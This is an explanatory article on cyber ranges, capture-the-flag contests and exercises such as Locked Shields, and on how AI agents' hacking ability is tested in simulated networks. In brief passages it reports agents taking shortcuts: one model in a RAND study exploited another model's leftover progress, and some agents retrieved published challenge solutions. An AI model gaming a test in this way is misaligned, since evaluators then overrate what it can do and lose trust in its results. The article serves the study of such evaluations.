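# Simulated cyber environments for training and testing human and AI players

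## Cyber ranges, exercises and their players

A simulated cyber environment is an isolated copy of a computer network in which people or programs attack and defend without harming real systems. The fullest kind is the cyber range, a closed network that an organisation builds for practice, experiments or tests. Its machines may be physical or virtual, meaning that they exist as software inside another computer. Armed forces, companies and universities train and test their security staff on ranges. More recently, governments and AI laboratories have begun to put AI systems into the same kind of network to measure what they could do to a real one. A player is any person, team or piece of software that acts in the environment to reach a goal, such as a student, a military team or an AI system.

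### Why practice needs its own network

The law is one obstacle to practising outside a cyber range. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter, damage or take information from many kinds of computer without authorisation. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, counts seven categories of prohibited conduct. A student who wants to practise breaking into computers therefore needs the owner's permission or a target of their own.

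Tests can cause accidents even when they are permitted. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes three accidents on networks that control machinery. Two happened when somebody ran only a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to learn which machines answer. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm swung 180 degrees, and the person in the room happened to be out of reach. The other sweep, run to take an inventory, froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third accident, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

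Industrial controllers are an extreme case, since many have old processors and slow networks that a scan can overwhelm. Duggan acknowledges that staff can reboot, restore or replace most office systems with little interruption, and many organisations invite testers to break into their live networks. But they cannot easily run the same test twice, because the defenders now know what happened, somebody has changed the passwords, and the next tester meets a different network. *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2015), a briefing on the US Defense Department's own range, gives repeatability as one reason to have a range, since staff can return it to a saved starting point, reconfigure it and repeat a complex test. They can also wipe every machine that hostile code has touched, which lets them test code that would be too dangerous to release on a working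 network.

The saved starting point matters because a player who inherits another player's progress does an easier task than the one being scored. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a set of hacking tasks and saw one model save time and money by exploiting the progress that a different model had left behind on the target.

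### From a single puzzle to a whole organisation

Practice formats range from a puzzle that one person solves in an hour to an exercise that involves an entire organisation. Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are at the small end. The player gets a target with a deliberate weakness and must exploit it to reach the flag, a hidden string of characters. Anyone who submits the right string has presumably exploited the weakness, so a judge need not watch. A typical challenge tests only one skill, such as finding the flaw in a login page or reading a badly encrypted file. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and can take skilled people weeks.

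A cyber range represents an organisation's local network, tools and applications and connects them to a simulated internet with web pages and email, according to the one-page *Cyber Ranges* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some ranges serve a single school, while Tamburello put the maximum size of the National Cyber Range at about 40,000 virtual machines. Some ranges run real software on virtual machines (emulation), and others use rules to calculate what each action would have done (simulation).

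Exercises involve the staff who would have to respond to an emergency. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two common types, functional and tabletop. In a functional exercise, people carry out their emergency duties in a simulated working environment, which may well be a range. In a tabletop exercise, they only talk. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the tabletop as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario. The facilitator sets the scene, then introduces updates, such as the discovery that customer records are for sale, and the participants work out who would do what. Because a tabletop needs no equipment, it can include lawyers, press officers and directors alongside technicians, and so can cover more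 of an organisation than most ranges do. But it doesn't test whether participants can do what they say they would, such as restore the backups.

### What happens in an intrusion

An attacker might target a company with a few hundred office computers, some servers and one database worth stealing. The attacker begins with reconnaissance to learn which machines exist, which services they offer and which of those services have known weaknesses. The defender can see a network scan because one machine suddenly contacts hundreds of others within minutes. Reading the company's website and its employees' public profiles leaves no such trace.

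Next the attacker needs a foothold, meaning control of one machine. Often an employee provides it by opening an attachment in a deceptive email, a trick known as phishing. The defender might catch the email, or notice an unfamiliar program on the employee's computer that keeps contacting the same outside address for instructions. Sometimes a foothold already exists. In the assessment described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the agency's testers got in through a web shell left over from a third party's earlier security assessment. A web shell is a small program that accepts commands through a web server.

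A single office computer rarely holds what an attacker wants, but it may well hold credentials (saved passwords or the digital tokens used in their place). Security software on the machine can raise an alert when an unfamiliar program reads the system's password store. If it doesn't, the defender's job gets much harder, because the attacker then logs in as a real employee.

The attacker uses stolen credentials to move to other machines, which security staff call lateral movement. Each login is valid, so the defender has to notice unusual ones, such as a login to an engineering server at three in the morning under an accounts clerk's name. Finally, the attacker copies the database, encrypts the company's files for ransom or shuts something down. The defender can also see a large flow of data out of the network, but only late in the attack.

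CISA's authorised intrusions into real organisations give some idea of what defenders notice in practice. Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening* describes one case in which the agency's team phished its way onto two workstations, moved to a misconfigured server and took full control of every workstation connected to the organisation's device-management system. Multi-factor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive system. The organisation's tools did not detect the team's lateral movement or remote-control traffic. When the team then tried to provoke a response, the organisation did not react to most of its actions.

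Results that CISA published in August 2026 are more mixed. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, one organisation's security staff stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while another organisation received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA then resumed the test at the first organisation on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, and eventually took over both networks. A few cases can't establish how often defenders catch intruders in general, but at the second organisation, alerts made little difference without somebody to act on them.

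Range designers build the same sequence into their networks. In AISI's range The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated corporate network takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft and lateral movement among the steps, and the goal is to obtain data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which count separately towards the score.

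### Red, blue and white teams

In exercises with an attacker and a defender, the red team attacks, the blue team defends and the white team referees. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary. Its purpose is to improve the organisation's security by demonstrating what a successful attack does and which defences work. The blue team typically defends over a significant period and in realistic working conditions. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, the white team enforces the rules, scores the teams, answers questions, makes sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work and draws lessons afterwards.

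The meanings of the team names vary somewhat. "White team" can also mean the few people who know beforehand about an unannounced red-team test, and some organisations have a "blue team" that reviews networks for weaknesses without an attacker present. Larger exercises add further colours, such as a green team that keeps the network running. Red against blue is still the standard arrangement, and *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) found it in 67% of the ranges it surveyed.

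Not every range includes every kind of player. The ranges on which AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had an attacker but no active defender, meaning no person or program watched the network and responded during the run. The model was also not penalised for setting off alarms. The lack of a defender is a large omission compared with CISA's August results, in which one organisation stopped an intrusion within minutes that would have continued in such a range. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and live incident response. Sperisen and colleagues also call for active defenders, but warn that such tests cost far more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

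### From hacking contests to AI agents

The red team comes from military planning. During the Cold War, the US armed forces popularised designated enemy teams, which tried to find weaknesses in a strategy before a real adversary did, as WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) recounts.

The first CTF took place in 1996 at the fourth DEF CON, a hacker conference, as a substitute for the real attacks with which hackers had competed until then. CTF Wiki's *History of CTF* describes the early contests as improvised and run mostly by volunteers, with no clear rules or purpose-built platform. Each team brought its own target and defended it while attacking everyone else's. By 2017, according to DEF CON's *The Last CTF Talk You'll Ever Need*, there was a nearly year-round circuit of contests, and the organisers of the DEF CON final needed months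 to prepare it.

Universities wanted somewhere to study dangerous software, and the DETER testbed gave researchers a contained network for experiments with worms, viruses and attacks that flood a service with traffic. USC Viterbi's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range* describes the testbed, whose staff brought that experience to the National Cyber Range. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed the range between 2009 and 2012, then transferred it to the Defense Department's test organisation in October 2012. *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) mentions seven large-scale experiments for the department. The range has since grown into a group of facilities that, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* page, are used for testing, workforce training and mission rehearsal.

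Programs became players before chatbots were common. Researchers built simulated networks, or "gyms", where programs could learn by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error to earn a reward. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyses CAGE Challenge 2, a contest in which each competitor submitted a program to defend a simulated network against several attackers. The attackers were also programs, but they followed fixed rules. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the abilities of programs trained by reinforcement learning rudimentary compared with the complexity of real networks.

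The newer kind of player is the LLM agent. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, and an LLM agent is such a model using tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next action. In The Last Ones, the agent uses Kali Linux, an operating system that human testers also use and that comes with security-testing tools.

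AISI has tested these models since 2023, first by questioning them in chat, then with CTFs, and then on ranges it built. It changed methods each time because the earlier test had become too easy for the models. A version of Mythos Preview has since completed both ranges AISI was using. Commercial providers now offer ranges too. Hack The Box has one where customers can test AI agents alone or alongside human teams, according to BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents*.

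### Training, testing and comparing players

The same network can be used to train a player, test one or compare several, but each use has different requirements. To help people improve, instructors give hints and let them fail and start again, and NIST lists real-time feedback as a benefit of a range. To train an AI agent, software adjusts the model itself based on many runs.

A test measures what the player can already do, and a hint would spoil the measurement. Grance and colleagues reserve "test" for equipment, such as checking whether a system survives a loss of power, and speak of "exercising" a plan and the people who carry it out. AI evaluators, by contrast, apply "test" to the player. AISI, for example, uses the network in The Last Ones to test a model.

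Comparing human and AI players is harder because the conditions have to be fair to both. The RAND researchers first gave a set of CTF challenges to novices and people with technical backgrounds, who had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. These participants almost never solved the more difficult challenges. The researchers later gave the same set to Claude Code, an LLM agent, which solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance. This is good evidence of what a novice can now do with a publicly available tool, but weaker evidence of how people compare with machines, because the agent ran on a newer model than the participants' chatbots and could execute its own commands, while a chatbot's user has to carry out each suggestion by hand.

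## How the simulated network is built and what makes it realistic

The network is one of the conditions that must be fair. Designers build it in layers: machines and their software, the connections between them, weaknesses for an attacker to find, ordinary users, security tools, and a way to reset everything afterwards. Each layer makes the range more like a real organisation, but it also takes work to build and can introduce mistakes that change the test.

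### Machines and connections

Most machines in a range are virtual, and staff start them from an image, a saved disk with the operating system and programs already installed. *CybORG* (Baillie, Standen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a gym of the same name for programs that attack or defend networks. The user creates a network by writing a short text file that lists the machines, the actions open to each team, and the subnets, which are sections of a network with their own range of addresses. Other files describe each type of machine, including its operating system, the services it runs and the passwords it accepts. CybORG can then rent virtual machines from Amazon's cloud service, connect them as described and run several copies of the network at once, as far as the budget allows.

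In real software, a weakness may sit on a page that appears only after a user has logged in and placed an order. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI agents, includes 15 real web applications, such as the publishing system WordPress. The most successful agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 35% of the weaknesses that were two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those that were six away. A made-up application with three pages would be too small to show this difference. However, the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the effort of installing, configuring and maintaining real software as a notable drawback of emulation.

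The layout determines what a player can reach. In an undivided network, one scan from the first machine might show everything. Liu and colleagues divided each of their eight simulated company networks into three to seven smaller ones, so the attacker has to take over a machine that connects to the next section and continue from there. Of the 156 machines, 43 are on an attack route and the other 113 are decoys. The agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have concentrated on the promising ones. The decoys therefore test a skill that a range full of vulnerable machines would not, but they also add 113 machines to set up and run.

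### Weaknesses

Designers can install software with a publicly known flaw, add a new flaw to working software, or use software with a real flaw that the public doesn't know about, called a zero-day. Of the 110 flaws in Liu and colleagues' web applications, 56 were publicly known, 36 were created by the team and 18 were zero-days. To create one of the flaws, the team removed a check in WordPress that stops users from reading files outside a permitted folder.

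Known flaws are the easiest to use because anyone can look them up. But a model may have read about them during training, in which case the test partly measures memory. Flaws that the designers invent avoid this problem but may look artificial. Zero-days are realistic and can't be looked up, but they take time to prepare. Liu and colleagues first reported theirs to the software's developers. In some cases they waited for a fix and then used the flaw as a known one.

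Real software also contains flaws that the designers never noticed. During the test, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw was real but not on the list of 110, and the team had to check such findings by hand.

### Users, security tools and logs

In a network without users, any connection is suspicious. Ordinary user activity gives attackers traffic to hide in and gives defenders false alarms to deal with. Baillie and colleagues mention Galaxy, an emulated network in which researchers trained attacking programs to blend their scans into a normal user's traffic.

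Simulated users are often crude. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) describes CybORG's "green agents" (unrelated to the green team that keeps an exercise running) as regular users who perform scans. Real employees mostly do other things, such as opening email, mistyping their passwords and saving customer lists in the wrong folder. Other environments use scripts to imitate more of this behaviour, but the scripts take work to write, and an observant player may notice repetition, such as an accounts clerk opening the same three files every morning.

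Security tools such as antivirus software, network monitoring programs and logs (the records that machines keep of logins, connections and errors) give an attacker's mistakes consequences. Some of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built have antivirus software and honeypots, which are fake services set up only to catch intruders. In some ranges, an AI agent plays a defender who reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Some machines also restart occasionally, which cuts off an attacker who has not arranged a way back in. When the antivirus software deleted an attacking agent's program, the agent could often alter the program and regain access. But the agents also kept triggering the honeypots and left warnings in the logs, so a range without these tools would have made them look much stealthier than they were.

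In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) call an exercise without a responsive opponent "a puzzle with a fixed solution". Several of them work for companies that sell ranges or security AI and so have an interest in more elaborate ranges, but their experiments show how much a defender can matter. In one military scenario, the attacking agent took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI defender was present. But when a defender is present, the attacker's score depends on the defender's skill, as Sperisen and colleagues warned. In another scenario, a smaller model played the defender, failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

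### Putting everything back

A range needs a saved starting point to prevent one player from inheriting another's progress, as happened with one model in the RAND study. Staff usually save the starting point as a snapshot, a restorable copy of a virtual machine.

Resetting can be slow. Baillie and colleagues considered the DETER testbed impractical for machine learning because it used local physical hardware and could take a long time to set up. Galaxy restored its snapshots quickly but could run only one virtual machine on each physical computer. A simulator is much easier to reset because only its variables have to return to their starting values.

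The drawback of an exact reset is that players can remember the solution from earlier games. Microsoft noticed this with CyberBattleSim, a simulator it describes in *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021). People needed about 50 actions on average to win a small sample game at their first attempt, while the best possible solution took about 20. Because the network never changed, they could memorise the right sequence after a few games. To make memorising harder, CybORG randomises some values again at each reset, but this means that two players may not get exactly the same network.

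### One scan, simulated and emulated

CybORG's simulator represents each machine as a set of facts, such as its address, operating system and services. The simulator is a finite state machine, which means it holds a complete description of the network at one moment and has rules for moving to the next. Each action, such as using one machine to find out which services another offers, has preconditions, effects, a cost and a probability of success.

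When the player chooses to scan, the simulator checks the preconditions, which might be that the player controls the starting machine and that a route leads from there to the target. It then uses the probability to decide whether the scan succeeds. If it does, the simulator updates the description and returns the list of services. It keeps the rest of the description hidden because a real attacker would not see it either. No message crosses a network, and the process takes about a millisecond or less, since Baillie and colleagues designed the simulator to handle thousands of actions per second on one computer.

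In emulation, the same choice runs a real tool. CybORG logs in to a virtual machine and runs Nmap, a scanning program that human testers also use. Nmap sends messages to the target, whose operating system may or may not answer. If a firewall discards the messages, Nmap waits, resends them and eventually stops. The scan can take seconds or minutes, and it can miss a service that was slow to respond. It may also leave entries in the firewall's log for a defender to find. CybORG then converts Nmap's output into the simulator's format, so the same program can play in both modes.

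A simulator has delays, errors and log entries only if somebody has written rules for them. In *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), each action needs two definitions, a rule for the simulator and a command for the emulator. The simulator also tracks individual files and network connections, to reduce the number of attacks that succeed in simulation but would fail on a real machine.

The difference in speed matters most for programs that learn by trial and error. In an early experiment, Baillie and colleagues let a program play up to 1,000 games of up to 1,000 actions each. A million actions take about 17 minutes at a thousand per second, but would take almost four months if each took ten seconds on real machines. Running several copies of the network at once would shorten that time but cost more. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) describe the same conflict between the fidelity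 of emulation and the speed of simulation, which is needed to play large numbers of training games. Their training environment, CyGIL, also offers both, as does Cyberwheel, a later environment presented in *Towards high fidelity training environment autonomous cyber defense agents*.

### A simpler simulator

CyberBattleSim leaves out far more than CybORG does. It begins after the break-in, when the attacker already controls one machine, and covers only the spread to other machines. The network is a graph of nodes, each with a value, some properties and a few planted weaknesses. The attacker can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine, or connect to another machine. It has no separate scanning action, so it learns about other machines from the results of its attacks.

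No attack code runs. Each weakness is a rule that states where the weakness applies, how likely an attack is to succeed and what the attacker gains, such as a password or control of the machine. Microsoft also supplies a basic defender that detects attacks with fixed probabilities. It responds by wiping and reinstalling the infected machine, which takes several turns in the simulation.

Microsoft calls CyberBattleSim "simplistic" and gives reasons for keeping it that way. Researchers can study how a network's layout affects an attacker's spread without modelling the traffic on it. The simplicity is also a safeguard, because nobody can use a program trained in the simulator directly on a real network. But because the simulator has no traffic, a defender in it can't learn to recognise an intruder from unusual traffic.

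### When the rules are wrong

CybORG can run a network in simulation or on virtual machines, so the simulator can be checked against real software. Standen and colleagues trained 21 attacking programs in the simulator, and all of them learned to take over a small simulated network. They then ran each program ten times against virtual machines with the same layout. The programs succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Almost half of the programs succeeded every time, while four never succeeded.

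Some failures may have been bad luck, since real attack tools sometimes fail. But Standen and colleagues took the programs that failed every time as a sign that the simulation itself was flawed. One program never took a step needed to get around the firewall, probably because it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's reports that was missing from the emulator's. The simulator and emulator did not match perfectly even on this very simple network, which had only three machines, including the attacker's own.

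Emulation can reveal such errors, but *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, notes that CybORG's emulator was closed source, which left outside researchers with only the simulator. Simulators also have ordinary bugs. *CybORG++* (2024) offers a debugged version of the environment for CAGE Challenge 2, a contest for programs that defend networks. Programs trained on the original version may have learned behavior that depends on its bugs.

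### Technical, behavioural and task fidelity

"High fidelity" can mean very different things. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses the phrase for CAGE Challenge 4, a newer CybORG contest with several subnets, five cooperating defenders and games of 500 steps. The contest is a simulation, and the same paper elsewhere calls CybORG's simulation mode low-fidelity. Both descriptions are defensible, because the first concerns the complexity of the scenario and the second concerns the underlying software. It is clearer to judge fidelity separately for the technology, the behaviour of the other people in the network, and the player's task.

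Technical fidelity is how much the machines, software and connections behave like real ones. Emulation is usually better at this, although an emulated network can still have unrealistic passwords or an implausible layout.

Behavioural fidelity is how closely the users, attackers and defenders act like real ones. Du and colleagues used two attackers provided by CybORG. Beeline goes more or less straight for its target, while Meander tries to gain control of every machine. Each follows a fixed strategy, so neither would abandon its plan after noticing a defender, as a human intruder might. Running the same attackers on real machines would improve technical fidelity but not behavioural fidelity.

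Task fidelity is how closely the player's problem resembles the real one, including the information, choices and time available. Du and colleagues asked 120 people to defend a CybORG network through a web page. The participants saw a table of machines, selected a row and pressed one of four buttons to monitor, analyse, remove malicious software or restore from a backup. This design lets researchers compare people with programs that have the same choices. But the task is not much like the work of a security analyst, who may have to search through logs, telephone a colleague or ask permission to shut down a server. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a similar limitation of CybORG, whose defenders lack some of the actions that human defenders have.

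A range can also end up testing a different skill from the one it was meant to test. AISI built a range called Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial control systems. When AISI first tried Claude Mythos Preview on it, the model got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack that equipment. A later version of the model completed the range.

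The purpose of a simulation determines how much of each kind of fidelity is worth building. A team practising its response to ransomware may struggle most with incomplete information, tired colleagues and a director who wants an answer by noon. A tabletop exercise can help with these problems despite having no technical fidelity, while an exact copy of the company's printers would not.

A learning program needs many repetitions that take little computing, at least at first. Baillie and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate if the program can finish its training in emulation. Some researchers need even less accuracy. *Automated Cyber Defence* describes Yawning Titan, a training environment so abstract that its actions don't correspond to realistic ones, and concludes that its makers apparently wanted a quick way to test learning methods. That is a reasonable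 use, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof that a program can defend a company.

When a range is used to test capability, the most important requirement may be that it has no shortcuts that are absent outside it. Baillie and colleagues give the example of CANDLES, a simulator in which an attacking program could "discover" a new way to exploit a flaw as one of its moves, while a real team would need considerable time and resources to do so. Emulated ranges can have shortcuts too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that some of their agents retrieved published solutions to security challenges. Cutting off access to the solutions would have prevented this, but making the machines more detailed would not.

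### Planted and unplanned routes

A route is the series of weaknesses an attacker exploits to reach the goal, each of which gets them past one obstacle. In many ranges, the designers planted a route. AISI describes its ranges as networks that experts arranged into sequential attack chains, starting from the point where the attacker first gets access. One route in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* starts with breaking into a company's internal wiki. The attacker finds passwords there, uses them to read the source code of another application, and discovers a new flaw in that code. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested broke into the wiki but did not search it thoroughly, so they missed the rest of the route.

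Designers who plant a route know that a solution exists, roughly how long it is and where to place the milestones. They can tell that a player who reached the wiki and stopped has completed the first of four steps. But a planted route can also give the player clues. If a password appears in a strange place, a designer probably put it there for a reason, whereas most oddities in a real network lead nowhere. Decoys weaken these clues but don't eliminate them.

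Some newer tests have no planted route. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber challenges and sets only a goal, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI's Zero Energy range has no deliberately planted route either, but the institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models found routes anyway. Success on such a test is better evidence that a player can find its own route, but failure is harder to interpret, because there may have been no route, or none that anyone could have found in the time available.

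Players can also find an unplanned route in a range that has a planted one. Whether they get credit depends on how the designers check for success. For the web applications, Liu and colleagues compare the address of the exploited flaw with those on their list, so the automatic check gives no credit for a real flaw at another address. For the company networks, they check whether the agent has left a marker file on each machine, which is less restrictive. They still warn that their checks may miss valid alternative routes.

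A configuration error can open an unplanned route that makes the test much easier. For example, the builders may intend an attacker to need ten steps to steal an administrator's password, but accidentally leave that password in an installation file on the first machine. A player that reads the file finishes almost at once, and the evaluators may wrongly credit it with a long attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error in Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

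A mistake of this kind need not spoil a test if the same opening, like a forgotten password, could plausibly exist outside the range. Real organisations leave openings too, such as the web shell that CISA's testers used, and finding them is part of an attacker's skill. An open connection to the computer that manages the range can spoil a test, because a real network would not have one.

Errors can also make a test harder or impossible. If a firewall rule blocks the only planted route, even a capable player will fail. The builders can catch this by having a person or a script follow the route before each run. If there is no planted route, they can't do this check, and they may have to read the records of individual runs to find out whether the player or the range caused a failure.

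## How human operators are trained and tested

Even on a range without errors, training requires someone to decide what people should learn, create situations that call for it, and go through their decisions with them afterwards. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Estonia, does this on a large scale in two annual exercises, Locked Shields for defenders and Crossed Swords for attackers.

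### Planning a defence exercise

CCDCOE has run Locked Shields since 2010. According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in the 2026 exercise. They formed 16 teams, which connected to the range from their own countries.

Planners start with the learning goals, because these determine what has to happen during play. If a team is meant to learn to restore a power-grid controller while keeping a government informed, the range needs a controller, the red team has to attack it, and somebody has to play the government. In Locked Shields the goals also include public communication, international law, national decision-making and digital forensics (working out what an intruder did from the traces left on a machine). In 2026 the organisers added an election system so that teams could practise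 protecting a vote.

In the scenario, each team plays a rapid reaction team that arrives to help Berylia, a fictional ally under sustained attack. The team therefore has to defend a network it did not build and learn its way around while the attacks are under way.

The 2023 exercise had 375 planners and developers for about 3,400 participants, or roughly one for every nine, according to a presentation from the German chamber of commerce IHK (2023). In March 2026, about a month before the main event, 16 teams played the Partners' Run, which the University of Tartu (2026) describes as the official preliminary run.

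Before live play, players get a briefing on the rules, which usually put the machines that run the exercise off limits and cover how teams report incidents. The rules also have to exclude defences that would work only in a game. For example, a blue team could keep out every intruder by disconnecting every machine, but that would also cut off Berylia's electricity. Organisers can discourage such disconnections by awarding points for services that stay available.

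### Live play and injects

In 2026 the teams had two days to defend Berylia's infrastructure against about 8,000 attacks. The targets included power grids, 5G networks, and systems for controlling satellites and managing battles. A CCDCOE representative told the defence publication Janes that the attacks ranged from defaced web pages and disinformation to the long, careful campaigns typical of state-backed groups (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026). People carried out the attacks live, so a blue team that fixed one weakness could expect the red team to look for another.

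Organisers also introduce injects, which are events other than network attacks and can arrive as an email, a telephone call or a fake news report. For example, a journalist might ask whether hackers have altered the voter register while the technicians are still trying to find out. The team must then decide what it can truthfully say and who is allowed to say it.

Injects let organisers test a skill that the attacks might never call for. A team that blocks every attack on the election system, for example, would otherwise get no practice at announcing a breach. Injects also make the exercise fairer, since every team can get the same question at the same time even when the attacks on their networks have gone very differently.

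### What the white team sees

The white team, which runs and judges an exercise, typically sees more than either side. It knows the scenario, learns from the red team which machines the red team controls, gets the results of automatic checks on the services, and reads the blue team's reports. From this information, the judges can identify a team's mistakes as well as its losses.

Suppose the red team takes over a mail server at 10:05, and at 11:30 the blue team reports that it has removed the intruder, but the red team is still there. Losing the server is a technical failure. The false report is a separate failure, because a government that relied on it might start sending confidential messages through the server again. A team that lost the same server but reported the loss promptly and accurately would deserve points for its report.

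Software can check whether a website is working, but it can't easily assess legal advice. If a team traces an attack to a computer in a neutral country and wants to disable that computer, a judge scoring the exercise would want to know whether anyone consulted the legal adviser first, which facts the adviser had, and who approved the decision. Two competent lawyers might still disagree about what the right advice was. A written marking scheme and a second, independent judge reduce the influence of personal opinion, although they don't remove it.

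The organisers then decide how much each part counts, which can change the winner. For example, one team might earn 90 out of 100 for technical defence and 50 for communication and law, while another earns 75 and 80. The first team wins by 82 to 76 if technical defence makes up 80% of the total, but loses by 70 to 77.5 if the two parts count equally. A joint team from Latvia and Singapore had the highest score in 2026, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026), but the other teams can't learn what they should practise from a ranking alone.

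In the debrief, the red team explains how it got in, and the blue team explains what it saw and why it acted as it did. The two accounts often differ. The blue team may learn that an alert it dismissed on the first morning was the start of the attack. Debriefs work best while people still remember their reasons, and *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017), from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, addresses the problem of giving feedback promptly. Going through the logs of a large exercise takes time, so the quickest feedback is often little more than a scoreboard.

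### Training the attackers

Defenders learn little from an exercise with a weak red team, so attackers need training too. The Crossed Swords exercise began as a technical workshop and now trains national red teams and the officers who command them. Members of the Locked Shields red team also practise there, according to NATO's Allied Command Transformation.

Crossed Swords is much smaller than Locked Shields. According to the IHK presentation, the 2021 exercise had 108 participants and 400 virtual machines, with about 200 systems as targets and 150 machines for the attackers' equipment and testing. Players have also had to work with people from very different professions. CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords Reached New Levels of Multinational and Interdisciplinary Cooperation* (2020) describes an exercise in Riga that combined hacking with physical force at several locations at once, with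 more than 120 participants, including special forces and military police.

175th Wing's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2025) reports that the 2025 exercise had two cyber headquarters, which played fictional nations. A headquarters plans an operation and its technical specialists carry it out, so an operation can fail at either level. The specialists might break into the right machine two hours after the special forces needed it, or they might break in on time but achieve nothing useful because headquarters picked a target of no military value.

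Attackers also face different legal decisions from defenders. Defenders mostly work on networks they have permission to control, while attackers may have to pass through somebody else's. In one edition of the exercise, operators entered simulated civilian networks modelled on those of telephone and power companies, and CyberScoop's *The reason a recent international cyber-exercise was so unique* mentions the legal grey areas that result. An operation that reached a military target through a power company's network but cut off a hospital's electricity would still count as a success if only captured machines were scored.

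### Does the training work?

Exercises are expensive, so it would be useful to know what people gain from them. Researchers can ask participants whether they liked the exercise, measure whether they learned anything, or find out whether they later did their jobs better. Most of the readily available evidence consists of participants' opinions.

Masaryk University has produced much research on the subject, partly because it has its own range, KYPO. The university has developed KYPO since 2013, and hundreds of people have trained on it, according to *CTF as a Service* (2026), which also warns that such platforms need considerable hardware and expertise. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (2018) describes two linked undergraduate courses at the university in which students built attack or defence games on KYPO and presented them at an open day. After three runs, students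 rated the courses positively and visitors said they had enjoyed the open day. The teachers concluded that the courses were strongly beneficial, but their evidence mainly shows satisfaction. They also acknowledged that covering so many subjects in the introductory course could make the teaching shallow.

A later study, *From Paper to Platform* (2024), followed 91 computing students at Masaryk who took part in one of three sessions of a tabletop exercise over three years. Because the exercise came at the end of a 13-week course on incident response, a student who handled the simulated incident well may have learned how to do so in the preceding weeks. To isolate the exercise's effect, teachers would have to test students immediately before and after it, preferably alongside a group that spent the same hours on something else.

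*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on large defence exercises, uses "perceived learning" as its main outcome. It asks participants, for instance, whether a scenario improved their understanding of how to respond to a threat. The paper accepts that students in ordinary classes can misjudge how much they have learned, but argues that people can judge themselves more accurately after a simulation and debrief because they see concrete results of their actions. It also cites research linking perceived learning to people's intention to use what they learned, and to real-world application.

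This argument is plausible, but it depends on the debrief, because a team that never learns about an intruder it missed has no reason to rate itself lower. Comparing participants' ratings with their performance in a second, unfamiliar scenario would be a better check.

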